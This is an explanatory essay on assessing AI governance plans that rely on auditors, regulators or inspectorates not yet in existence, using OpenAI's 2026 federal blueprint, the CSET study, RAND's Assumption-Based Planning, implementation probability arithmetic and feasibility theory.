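# Assessing AI governance plans that depend on institutions or actors not yet in existence

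## What it means for a plan to depend on an actor that does not exist

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and agreements that determine who may build and release AI systems, on what conditions, and who checks that those conditions are met. Most recent plans focus on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these plans assign a decisive task to an actor that does not yet exist, such as a corps of independent auditors, a technically able regulator or an international inspectorate. A reader judging such a plan has to ask whether the task is the right one and whether anyone will exist to carry it out.

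OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for US federal law, proposes, for example, that large frontier developers "retain an independent third party" every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements. The audit would cover the developer's internal controls, its governance structures and how it carries out its own safety framework. The blueprint does not name any third parties to do these audits.

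The blueprint does address the supply of assessors later, under a separate duty. Developers above certain capability thresholds would undergo periodic technical assessments, which only organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards center in the US Department of Commerce, could conduct. CAISI would first have to write the standards, set up the certification process and give grants to groups that might become assessors. To do this, it needs a permanent legal basis and money from Congress. In a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, which takes the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) concluded that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today" and that the annual audit implicitly depends on the same pool. On her reading, the audit depends on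 Congress acting first so that CAISI can help develop the auditors.

The gap extends beyond OpenAI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, each company will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check whether its safety controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it also does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check the accord's text for the omission.

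### Who checks, and what a plan consists of

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do (write working malware, for instance), how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators run these tests, and red teamers are evaluators who attack a model to make it fail. In an audit, an auditor examines a company's records and controls and gives an opinion on whether the company met a written standard. "Assessor" covers both evaluators and auditors. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make companies comply. It may test models itself, or rely on assessors and decide who qualifies as one.

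Desai notes that technical evaluators understand model behavior and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system. A plan that relies on "auditors" may therefore need two professions, or one that combines them.

Plans call for outsiders because AI developers currently do most of the governance work themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. He wants federal law to change that, and in the meantime supports SB 813, a California bill that would designate qualified assessors.

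*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, breaks governance plans into four questions, which help show where an outside checker fits: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. In OpenAI's audit clause, the aim is to limit severe risks, the thing to govern is the developer's safety practice, an independent third party does the checking, and the tool is a yearly audit against common standards. The CSET analysts left out a fifth question, when to govern, because the plans they read rarely discussed the order of their steps. That omission matters for a plan with a missing actor, because somebody has to create the auditor before any audit can take place.

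A plan depends on another actor when it cannot reach its goal unless that actor does its part. Every plan has dependencies, and most are harmless. Whistleblower protection, for example, depends on courts, which already exist. Khan counts it among the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to legislate because earlier statutes provide a template. A dependency becomes a problem when the actor cannot yet do what the plan requires of it.

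### Assumed and specified actors

Plans vary in how fully they describe an actor that does not yet exist. An assumed actor is a person, body or state that a plan gives a task without identifying it or saying who will create or fund it. A specified actor is one whose founder, funding, staff, powers and start date are set out in the plan.

OpenAI's blueprint comes close to fully specifying CAISI but leaves the yearly auditors far less defined. Congress would establish CAISI, which would hire under rules like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor program, and bring in experienced AI researchers for temporary tours of duty. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, but it could not block a release. OpenAI asks for "sufficient funding" without naming a sum, and it sets no date for mandatory evaluations, which would begin once CAISI has the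 expertise and capacity for them. The developers that retain the yearly auditors would presumably pay their fees, and some auditors might receive grants, but the blueprint doesn't specify how many auditors there would be, what qualifications they would need or when they would start.

Even when a plan specifies who will create an actor and by when, the actor may never appear, for instance because Congress doesn't fund it. An actor that a plan merely assumes may also emerge without anyone planning it. Specifying these details matters because readers can then check whether the named founder acted by the stated date.

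### Five kinds of absence

"Does not exist" is loose shorthand, because an actor can be missing in several ways and each calls for a different remedy.

In the simplest case, the body a plan relies on has not been created. A plan that needs international inspectors, for example, has to include founding an inspectorate as one of its steps. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, cites academic calls for an international regulatory agency for AI and for a G20 coordinating committee. Five years later, diplomacy was still at an early stage. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Secretary-General called for a global governance system.

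A body may also exist in name only. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as an interagency group of senior officials, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, or by early February 2027. The group may become substantial, but until it delivers, a plan that depends on it is relying on a body that has only been announced.

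A plan can also depend on a body that exists and works but is too small for the task. Khan worries about this with CAISI. A draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and she expects shortages of experts, whom industry can pay more, and of secure computing facilities for classified work. These shortages would matter a great deal under OpenAI's blueprint, because a developer may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline for an evaluation, so the check would weaken as CAISI's workload grew.

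A larger staff does not help a checker that lacks access or legal power. Stix distinguishes an investigator with the legal right to demand all documents and data, including internal ones, from one that relies on public information or whatever the investigated party chooses to hand over. In June 2026, the US government was the second kind of investigator. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order had set up a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily, so even a much larger staff could not vet a system whose developer declined.

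Finally, a capable body may already exist but have been built for another purpose. Accountants are the obvious candidates for AI audits. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, recently joined with AIUC, which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme. They plan to combine SOC 2 examinations, a standard check of how a service company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai calls this a promising step, but adds that better methods do not make the assessors competent or independent. The combined check is also narrower than the task in OpenAI's blueprint, since it assesses whether a business can trust an AI agent rather than whether a frontier developer has contained a catastrophic risk.

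One actor can have several of these defects at once. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would be short of staff and unable to stop a release, and more funding would fix only the staff shortage.

### Adapting an old body or founding a new one

When no suitable body exists, planners can change an existing institution or create a new one, and the European Union's AI Act involved both. As Stix describes it, the European Commission's 2021 proposal gave work to existing market surveillance authorities, whose remit would probably be extended. It also called for bodies to test, certify and inspect AI systems, and she expected new ones to form to meet the demand.

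Stix's case for founding a new institution is that one designed for its purpose might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than a long struggle to restructure an old one. The case for adapting an existing institution also rests partly on speed. Governments facing unexpected change turn to the institutions and legal texts they already have, because this can take less time than developing new ones. New institutions are also difficult to change once in place, and they constrain later governance, which is a serious drawback when nobody can forecast the technology. Stix does not weigh these considerations against each other. They conflict less than they seem to, because the speed of extending an old body's remit depends on how closely its skills and powers already fit and how much of its structure would have to be replaced.

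The choice bears directly on the auditors in OpenAI's blueprint. Khan points out that private, government-certified assessors make sense when officials can't handle all the assessments themselves, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With roughly five frontier developers, she argues, the government could conduct the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. She allows that the volume may grow as model versions and internal deployments multiply, which would favor a mix of government and private assessors. Her alternative still depends on capacity that doesn't exist, since CAISI would need many more people. But enlarging an agency is easier than creating a profession, and the blueprint gives no reason for choosing the harder task.

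### Actors that are not institutions

The missing actor can be an existing state that is unwilling to do what the plan requires. A plan for an international limit on AI development, for example, may assume that the United States and China will both accept inspection. One or both may be unwilling, and Brookings saw the divide between them widening in the summer of 2026. In that case, the plan lacks a government's decision to take part, which building new institutions would not supply.

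Funders and insurers raise a similar problem. A plan that relies on grants to train assessors needs a legislature or foundation that will pay for years. One that relies on insurers to charge careless developers more needs insurers that are willing to write the policies and can tell careless developers from careful ones.

A plan may depend on an actor that exists when the plan is written but later disappears, even if that actor is only a team inside a company. In its 2023 statement on frontier risk, OpenAI assigned research on aligning AI systems with human intentions to its Superalignment team, which it has since disbanded.

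### How common the assumption is

The CSET study provides the best evidence on how often AI plans rely on actors that do not yet exist. Narayanan and colleagues chose five proposals from different sources. Each proposes concrete policy actions and, with the partial exception of Zero Trust AI Governance, focuses on frontier systems.

| Proposal | Origin | Aim | Actors with a task |
|---|---|---|---|
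| OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk | Company, October 2023 | Protect humanity from frontier AI risks, including catastrophic ones | OpenAI's own teams, a safety board shared with Microsoft, outside red teamers, the Alignment Research Center (now METR) |
| Zero Trust AI Governance | Three civil society groups, August 2023 | Reduce harms by changing companies' incentives | Congress, federal agencies, developers, third-party auditors with full access |
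| Frontier AI Regulation | 24 scholars, July 2023 | Minimize severe risks to public safety | Developers, outside experts, governments, regulators, third-party auditors and red teamers |
| SB-1047 | California bill, February 2024; vetoed that September | Mitigate frontier risks while promoting innovation and fair access | Developers, third-party auditors, computing providers, a state agency, the Attorney General |
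| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks | Four US senators, April 2024 | Reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without harming innovation | Congress, an oversight entity, developers, computing providers |

The analysts defined an assumption as a condition that must be true for a proposal to be effective, and they derived assumptions from how each proposal's parts fit together. They used the "why" of each plan to identify its view of which risks matter and who should have primary oversight. They compared "why" and "what" with "how" to assess whether the tools would achieve the aim. The comparison most relevant here was between "who" and "how", which tested whether the plan names actors who can use the tools it prescribes. The analysts wrote that those actors "must exist, now or in the future", and must have the capacity for the work. They counted an assumption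 as shared if at least two of the five proposals relied on it.

Four of the five proposals assumed that a third-party auditing ecosystem exists, with the capacity and access to audit AI systems. Four also assumed that government has the talent for technical tasks such as standard-setting, and four that developers can turn high-level guidance into practice. The proposals agreed less on techniques, with only two or three agreeing on most of them, such as watermarking or monitoring computing power. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that the auditors were ready, citing earlier research on auditors who lack independence and on badly scoped audit standards. They also warned that policymakers who adopt several plans could overburden the actors that those plans share.

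The fifth proposal, the senators' framework, also relies on an actor that may not exist yet, in this case a regulator. It is probably the exception in not assuming an auditor, since it is the only one of the five with no outside auditor or tester among its actors. But its central "oversight entity" could be a new agency, an existing agency or a coordinating group between agencies, and the senators left that choice to Congress.

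The "four of five" figure comes from one team's reading of five documents and does not estimate a rate for AI plans in general. The sample is centered on the United States, all five proposals date from 2023 or 2024, and the analysts say that the proposals do not represent their sectors. The study also phrases its assumptions in the present tense, but a footnote concedes that the proposals may have meant that auditors would exist later. That seems likely for at least one of them, since Frontier AI Regulation urged governments to encourage the creation of a third-party compliance ecosystem, which implies that one was not yet in place. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, with its grants and certification process, also treats auditors as something still to be created. Some authors therefore know that the auditors are missing and have begun to describe what it would take to produce them, but the White House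 accord went ahead without such a description.

When a plan depends on an actor that does not exist, the next questions are whether the plan would fail without that actor, whether anyone could create the actor in time, and whether it would be capable and independent enough to do the job. It also matters whether a law can create the actor, what remains of the plan if the actor is never created, and whether the plan is still worth proposing despite this gap.

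## Telling essential assumptions from incidental ones

A plan that relies on outside auditors makes dozens of assumptions, and most of them could fail without doing the plan much harm. The CSET analysts' list shows which assumptions several AI plans share, but a shared assumption may not be essential. Military planners, aid agencies and scholars of public administration have each developed a way to judge which assumptions matter. Military planners use theirs to list the assumptions to watch and act on, aid agencies use theirs to decide whether to start a project, and the scholars use theirs to calculate a rough probability that a plan with many steps will succeed.

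### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning to help the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure that starts instead from an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that matter and could fail. For each one, they define warning signs, steps to keep the assumption true, and preparations for its failure. The yearly audit in OpenAI's blueprint is a convenient test case because it has no auditors yet.

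In this method, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. Planners rarely write all of theirs down, so the RAND team looked for them in the planners' choices. An army that decides to stress offensive operations must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. We learn much less from a promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers, since no army would set out to produce poor ones. The same test works on the audit clause. Nobody would object to an audit being "independent", but making it "yearly" is a choice that makes sense only if a developer's safety controls stay recognizably the same for about twelve months. Preferring a third party to government staff makes sense only if private firms can find the people to do the audits.

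Unwritten assumptions often matter most. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the sample they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.

The original report, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "important" only if its failure would force planners to change the plan significantly. The Army had spent a great deal of effort and money preparing to fight alongside allies, but the assumption that it would do so was not important in this sense, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title renamed important assumptions "load-bearing".

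An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false before the planning horizon, the latest date that the planners consider. The event does not have to be likely. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. The Soviet threat then disappeared, though planners at the time would not have picked that as the most plausible way for the assumption to fail.

Experts tend to extrapolate from current events, so the RAND team used an exercise to discourage this. It asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's missions in it. The team was interested in the questions because each pointed to a change that an expert considered possible and relevant. Fourteen people finished all three rounds. The team matched their questions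 with the 23 assumptions and selected four pairs for further analysis. One pair matched the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in global stability with the question of whether the United States was still the world's policeman.

For a yearly outside audit, with a horizon at the end of 2028, an illustrative sorting might look like this:

| Assumption | If it is false | Load-bearing? | What could break it by the end of 2028 |
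|---|---|---|---|
| Enough qualified assessors exist when the duty begins | Developers cannot comply, or they buy weak audits | Yes | Congress passes the duty without the money; developers hire the assessors away |
| Developers open internal records and models to assessors | Assessors judge only what a company shows them | Yes | A developer refuses on grounds of security or trade secrets |
| Someone acts on a bad report | Audits inform the public but may change nothing | Yes | The responsible agency lacks the staff to pursue a case |
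| Courts enforce the duty | Developers can ignore it | Yes | Very little |
| CAISI gives grants to new assessors | Developers' fees may still attract some firms | Probably not | Congress cuts the grants |

The first three assumptions need attention. The plan depends just as much on the courts, but planners can leave that assumption alone because it is very unlikely to fail within two years. The grants could easily disappear, though their loss alone would probably not force a major change.

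An assumption can be essential to a particular plan but incidental to its goal, so a planner also has to decide whether to test the clause or its aim. The clause assumes private auditors, and Congress would have to rewrite it if none appeared. The aim could still be met, since government staff might do the audits, as Khan proposes.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

For each assumption that is load-bearing and vulnerable, planners choose signposts, which are observable events that show whether the assumption still holds. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues struggled to find one for the possibility that the United Nations would take over peacekeeping from the United States. One UN intervention would prove little, and even seven in a row might not be conclusive.

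The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had more success. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet supplies to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners reasoned that Soviet political reform could end the limit, so they identified the people who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985.

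Good signposts for the audit plan would be a vote by Congress to fund the grants, CAISI's certification of its first assessor, and the number of certified assessors a year before the duty begins. The number of firms advertising AI audits would be a poor signpost, because any consultancy can advertise one. Planners should also name who will watch each signpost, since CAISI would be badly placed to report its own delays.

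A shaping action makes an assumption more likely to hold, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of driving an unreliable car to a dinner date, taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action. The grants and certification in OpenAI's blueprint are shaping actions, because they would help create the assessors the plan needs. A hedging action would be to train some of CAISI's own staff as auditors, or to make developers keep records from the start in a form that a later auditor could examine. Either would limit the damage if no private auditors emerged.

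Hedges are harder to think of than shaping actions. The RAND team advises writing a scenario in which the assumption has already failed and working out what the organization would do. Suppose the audit duty takes effect in January 2028 with five developers and only two certified firms, one of which already consults for a developer. Someone then has to decide which developer the other firm audits first, and whether the remaining four are breaking the law. Congress could settle both points in the statute. Shell imagined a fall in gas prices, then worked to cut the platform's cost and declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s.

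Nobody can take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for timing. Planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning they would get, and how long the action would take. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time to complete it, or if it would work quickly after a failure that came without warning. Otherwise planners should consider taking it now. If assessors needed two years of training, and Congress's refusal to pay became clear only six months before the duty began, waiting for that signpost before starting the training would be a mistake. Guidance on which models to audit first could wait, because CAISI could write it in weeks.

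There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs in parallel, and they measure success by whether planners find the tool useful. Dewar also describes cases from his own practice. In late 2000, for instance, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed an unending economic boom, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. These accounts come from the method's developers, but the method's logic does not depend on them, and applying it takes little effort.

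Two limits matter more for AI plans. The method works best on mature plans, because a tentative plan, or one that ignores resource limits, hides the trade-offs that planners need to examine. OpenAI's request for "sufficient funding", for example, names no sum, so nobody can say which tasks CAISI would drop if it received half. The method also tends to consider failures one at a time. Scenario Plus' *Book Review* of Dewar's book objects that this is inadequate for complex safety-critical systems, where a serious accident may require five or more causes. An audit regime might survive either a shortage of assessors or patchy access to models, but fail if it faced both. Planners can partly address this objection by writing scenarios in which several assumptions fail together.

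### The killer-assumption test

Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) does not produce a recommendation to abandon a plan. Dewar writes that a plan's likelihood of success "does not drive ABP". Aid agencies, however, must decide whether to fund a project, and many do so using a logical framework, a table that sets out the project as a chain of conditional claims. If staff carry out the activities and certain outside conditions hold, the project will produce its outputs. If it produces those outputs and further conditions hold, it will achieve its purpose. A killer assumption is an outside condition that the project needs but that will probably not hold.

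The decision tree below combines Logframer's guidance for project designers (*Identify risks and assumptions with your stakeholders*, *Identifying risks and assumptions* and *Step 5*) with training slides from Capacity4dev, the European Commission's platform for development cooperation.

1. Is the condition within the managers' control? If it is, they should manage it as a risk and not list it as an assumption.
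2. Would its failure do much harm? If not, leave it out of the framework.
3. Is failure likely? If not, monitor the condition, even where the harm would be great.
4. Would a likely failure be fatal to the project? If it would be serious but not fatal, record the condition, monitor it and try to influence it.
5. Can the designers change the project to remove or greatly reduce a likely and fatal risk? If they can, they should. If they can't, they should probably not start.

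The slides on Capacity4dev give "Qualified experts can be identified" as an example of what is not an assumption. Finding experts is part of the managers' job, so they should plan for the difficulty. Whether something counts as an assumption depends on who is planning. OpenAI can only recommend a law, so the supply of assessors is largely outside its control. Congress can pay for training and set the start date, so for Congress, securing much of that supply is a task with a cost.

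Applying the tree to the audit clause favors redesigning it. A shortage of assessors would do serious harm, and it is likely if the duty begins soon, because Khan found that no adequate pool exists. The shortage would also make a clause that requires competent private audits from the first year unworkable. But Congress could begin the duty only once CAISI had certified a set number of assessors, or it could assign the early audits to government staff. Either change would remove the killer assumption. A law that imposed the duty on a fixed date and did nothing about the supply of assessors would fail the test.

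Unlike RAND's method, the tree can end in a decision to stop. Its weakness is that designers apply it to one condition at a time, with no fixed threshold for "likely". Five conditions that each have an 80 percent chance of holding could all pass, even though the plan needs all five to hold.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known treatment of that problem comes from a failed jobs program. In the late 1960s the US Economic Development Administration tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It planned to pay for a hangar and a terminal, then lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire these workers. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was available, local actors seemed favorable and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

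In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to ordinary causes. Many participants had to approve many decisions and then keep to what they had agreed. The book calls this "the complexity of joint action". Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points at which the program could not move forward until someone agreed. Together, these required 70 separate agreements, or clearances.

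They treat each clearance as an independent event and multiply the probabilities. If each clearance has an 80 percent chance, the chance of overall success falls below half after four, and the chance of obtaining all 70 is about one in six million. Even at 99 percent each, the program has slightly less than an even chance, so it can fail without any participant opposing it.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the audit plan needs five things to happen: Congress funds CAISI, CAISI certifies assessors, the assessors recruit enough staff, developers give them access, and an agency acts on their findings. If each has a probability of 0.8, independent of the others, the plan has about a 0.33 chance of succeeding (0.8^5), even though each step is likely to succeed.

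The result depends heavily on what counts as failure. Suppose each step allows two independent tries. For example, Congress could fund CAISI next year if it refuses this year. A step now fails only if both tries fail, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Each step's probability of success rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the whole plan's rises to about 0.82.

### Objections to multiplying

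Taken literally, the arithmetic implies that almost no federal program should work, yet some do. In a 1982 reply that used this paradox, the political scientist Elinor Bowen kept probability theory but added conditional probabilities and the additive rule, which gives the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Her version made success look much more likely and gave reasons for tactics that officials already use.

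Persistence is one of these tactics, and the second tries in the example show its value. Officials can also group clearances into packages. If the five steps became two packages, each with a 0.8 chance of success, the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.33 to 0.64, although an objection to any one part could block a whole package. Officials can also win early agreements that make later ones easier, or cut the policy back so that it needs fewer agreements. For the audit plan, packaging might mean putting the audit duty, CAISI's legal basis and its first years of funding into one bill.

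In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probability estimates and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. He suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, which the model's multiplication of probabilities treats as a burden. O'Toole notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland case after the fact. The case shows that a well-funded and popular program can stall on routine approvals, but it is no basis for estimating any other program's odds.

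Steps are also rarely independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI safety keeps strong political backing over the whole period. With backing, each of the five steps has a 0.98 chance; without it, each has a 0.26 chance. The average for each step is still 0.8, but the chance that all five succeed changes considerably:

| | One try at each step | Two tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.33 | 0.82 |
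| Steps that share political backing | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Shared backing doubles the plan's chance of success when each step can be tried only once, because the steps tend to succeed together. It also makes second tries less valuable. Trying again helps less when a step failed for a lasting reason than when it failed through bad luck, and a Congress that refused money for lack of interest will probably refuse again.

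One step can also make another less likely. A strict independence rule, for example, could disqualify firms that also advise developers, leaving fewer assessors. If a planner knows only that each of five steps has a 0.8 chance of happening, the chance that all five happen could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

Alternative routes also raise the odds. If the five-step plan has a chance of 0.33 and government staff could provide the same check with an independent chance of 0.5, the chance that at least one route works is about 0.66. Multiplying the probabilities along the private route alone gives the chance of private audits, which underestimates the chance that anyone competent will check the developers.

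Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common misuse of this arithmetic. A forecaster splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them to get a very low one. Yudkowsky argues that such forecasters do not raise their later estimates enough to reflect success at the earlier stages, avoid probabilities close to 1 and overlook other routes to the same outcome. His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 percent, and he won the nomination the following year. His win alone does not refute the forecast, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so 50 percent is then too low for the fourth.

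A planner can check for this error by also splitting the plan's failure into stages. If the estimated probabilities of success and failure are both 10 percent, the low numbers come from the splitting rather than from the evidence.

### When multiplication is sound

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance that all of them succeed, even when the steps depend on one another, if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In the example with political backing, the chance that CAISI certifies assessors is 0.8 before anyone knows whether Congress will fund it. Once Congress has funded CAISI, backing is probably strong, and the chance rises to about 0.92. The fifth step has a chance of about 0.98 once the first four have succeeded. Multiplying the five probabilities calculated this way gives the correct 0.68, whereas using 0.8 for every step gives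 0.33.

Every step in the chain must also be necessary, meaning that the goal can't be reached without it. Each probability must account for every attempt that could be made within the time limit, and no obstacle may be counted twice under different names. For example, "assessors recruit enough staff" and "enough qualified assessors exist" largely describe one event. Each estimate also needs some basis, such as how often legislatures have funded similar bodies. If there is no such record, a planner should use a range.

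Even rough numbers can show where effort would help most. Suppose that, given success so far, four of the plan's five steps each have a 0.95 chance of succeeding, and the fifth, securing enough assessors, has only a 0.3 chance. The plan then has about a 0.24 chance of success. Making the other four steps certain would raise that only to 0.30, while doubling the chance of securing enough assessors would raise it to about 0.49.

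## Whether the missing actor could come into existence

If a plan needs a missing actor, the planner next has to judge whether that actor could ever exist. Multiplying the probabilities of the plan's steps requires an estimate of how likely the actor is to come into existence, and a new kind of institution may have no record to base that estimate on. Political philosophers have spent the past two decades working out what it means to call a political goal feasible. Their work clarifies what the planner has to estimate, though it does not provide the estimate itself.

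### What "feasible" means

Roughly, an outcome is feasible if someone can bring it about. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions and outcomes in a historical context, and propose two tests. An outcome passes the binary test if the agent could reach it without breaking a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The scalar test measures how probable the outcome is if the agent tries, given soft constraints, which are economic, political and cultural conditions that make success less likely but can change.

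Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as conditional probabilities. O is the outcome, and A is an action that some agent could take within the relevant period:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A.
- The scalar feasibility of O is P(O | best A), where the best action is the one that gives O its highest chance.

The binary test rules out few governance plans, since no law of nature forbids an AI inspectorate. It can still rule out a plan for a particular date, because Lawford-Smith counts the absolute limits of a budget or workforce as hard constraints, even though they may later disappear. A claim that an actor is feasible therefore needs to say by when. For example, an audit duty that begins next month could fail the test for lack of trained people, but could pass if it began in 2030.

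*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) proposed that an outcome is feasible for an agent that would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. The condition "if it tried" separates feasibility from likelihood. *The feasibility issue* (Southwood) gives the example of Australia, which is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu but easily could. The Australian government would, however, have no reasonable prospect of ending recreational drug use, no matter how hard it tried.

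Suppose Congress would have a 0.8 chance of producing enough AI assessors by 2029 if it paid for their training, but there is only a 0.1 chance that it will pay. The feasibility of the outcome for Congress is 0.8, but the probability that enough assessors will exist by then is 0.08, assuming they can emerge in no other way. The obstacle is political will, so refining the training scheme would achieve little. If the two numbers were swapped, the probability would still be 0.08, but the scheme itself would need to change.

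People often run together four separate questions about a missing actor:

| Term | Question | Answer for an international AI inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Could it exist at all? | Yes |
| Feasible | How likely is it if a named agent tries? | Higher for the United States and China acting together than for the United Nations alone |
| Probable | How likely is it, all things considered? | Low while either power refuses to take part |
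| Desirable | Would it be good to have? | That depends on its powers and on who controls it |

Some philosophers also call a goal infeasible if reaching it would require too much sacrifice. Southwood objects that whether something can be done is a different question from whether it would require great sacrifice. Separating the two questions helps in policy disputes, because a company that calls outside audits "infeasible" may only mean that it does not want to pay for them.

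David Wiens defines feasibility by what is possible with our current stock of resources, in which he includes technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. He stresses that two goals may each be achievable alone but not together. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, calls goals that can be achieved together "co-feasible". Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies to Wiens that the resources that matter are those of the particular agent, and that an assessment should begin with one goal at a time. Starting that way suits a first screening, but a plan with several missing actors must also be tested for whether they could all exist together. A national testing center, private audit firms and an international inspectorate might each find enough experts only if the other two were not hiring.

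Founding a body is also different from keeping it going. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, separates accessibility ("Can we move from here to there?") from stability ("Can we stay there?"). Governments might set up an inspectorate in a moment of alarm and leave it once the alarm fades, which would make it accessible but unstable.

### Who would have to try

Lawford-Smith uses the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon spoil to illustrate the need for a named agent. Picking all the grapes is feasible if a fruit-pickers' union is nearby and free. It is not feasible if there is only one willing picker among many unwilling people, even though there are enough people to do the work. Unlike the union, the crowd has no procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. She therefore counts individuals and organized groups as agents but excludes uncoordinated collections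 of people.

By this standard, the claim that "the international community could create an inspectorate if it tried" is almost uninformative, because it assumes that all the governments try together, and getting them to do so is the main difficulty. Lawford-Smith avoids this problem by assuming effort only from the agent under assessment and treating everyone else's motives as part of the circumstances. On this account, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on him letting them leave.

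The same outcome can therefore have different feasibility for different agents. In the example above, the feasibility for Congress was 0.8. Suppose a campaign group's best effort would raise the chance that Congress pays from 0.1 to 0.15. The feasibility for the group is then 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12. A plan that calls the assessors "feasible" without specifying for whom may lead readers to use 0.8 when they should use 0.12.

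If we assume that an agent will try, we can also overlook that it may be unable to. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water, though he would easily save a drowning person if he did. Gilabert deals with such cases by asking separately whether the agent can make the decision, carry out the action and produce the intended effect. An organization that works by consensus may be unable to make the decision, even when most of its members want to act.

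Southwood has a more basic doubt about requiring an agent at all. He suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might come about only as its core institutions gradually evolve, without any person or group establishing it. An auditing profession could grow in a similar way, with firms selling AI audits because customers want them and common standards following later. An actor may therefore still appear when a plan names no founder, but nobody is responsible for having it ready on time, which is a serious weakness if the plan has a start date.

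### The no-agent objection

If an actor does not exist, it is unclear how a plan can give it a duty. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An actor has a duty to do something only if doing it is feasible for that actor. Brennan and Southwood call this "ought-implies-feasibility", a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can".
2. Only an agent, meaning a person or an organized group, can carry out a duty.
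3. A body that nobody has founded is not an agent.
4. The body therefore has no duties, and the sentence "the auditor should check every developer each year" binds nobody.

One response is to read the sentence as a conditional: if someone becomes the auditor, they should check every developer. Laws often define the duties of an office before anyone fills it. This reading makes the sentence meaningful, but it gives nobody a reason to fill the office.

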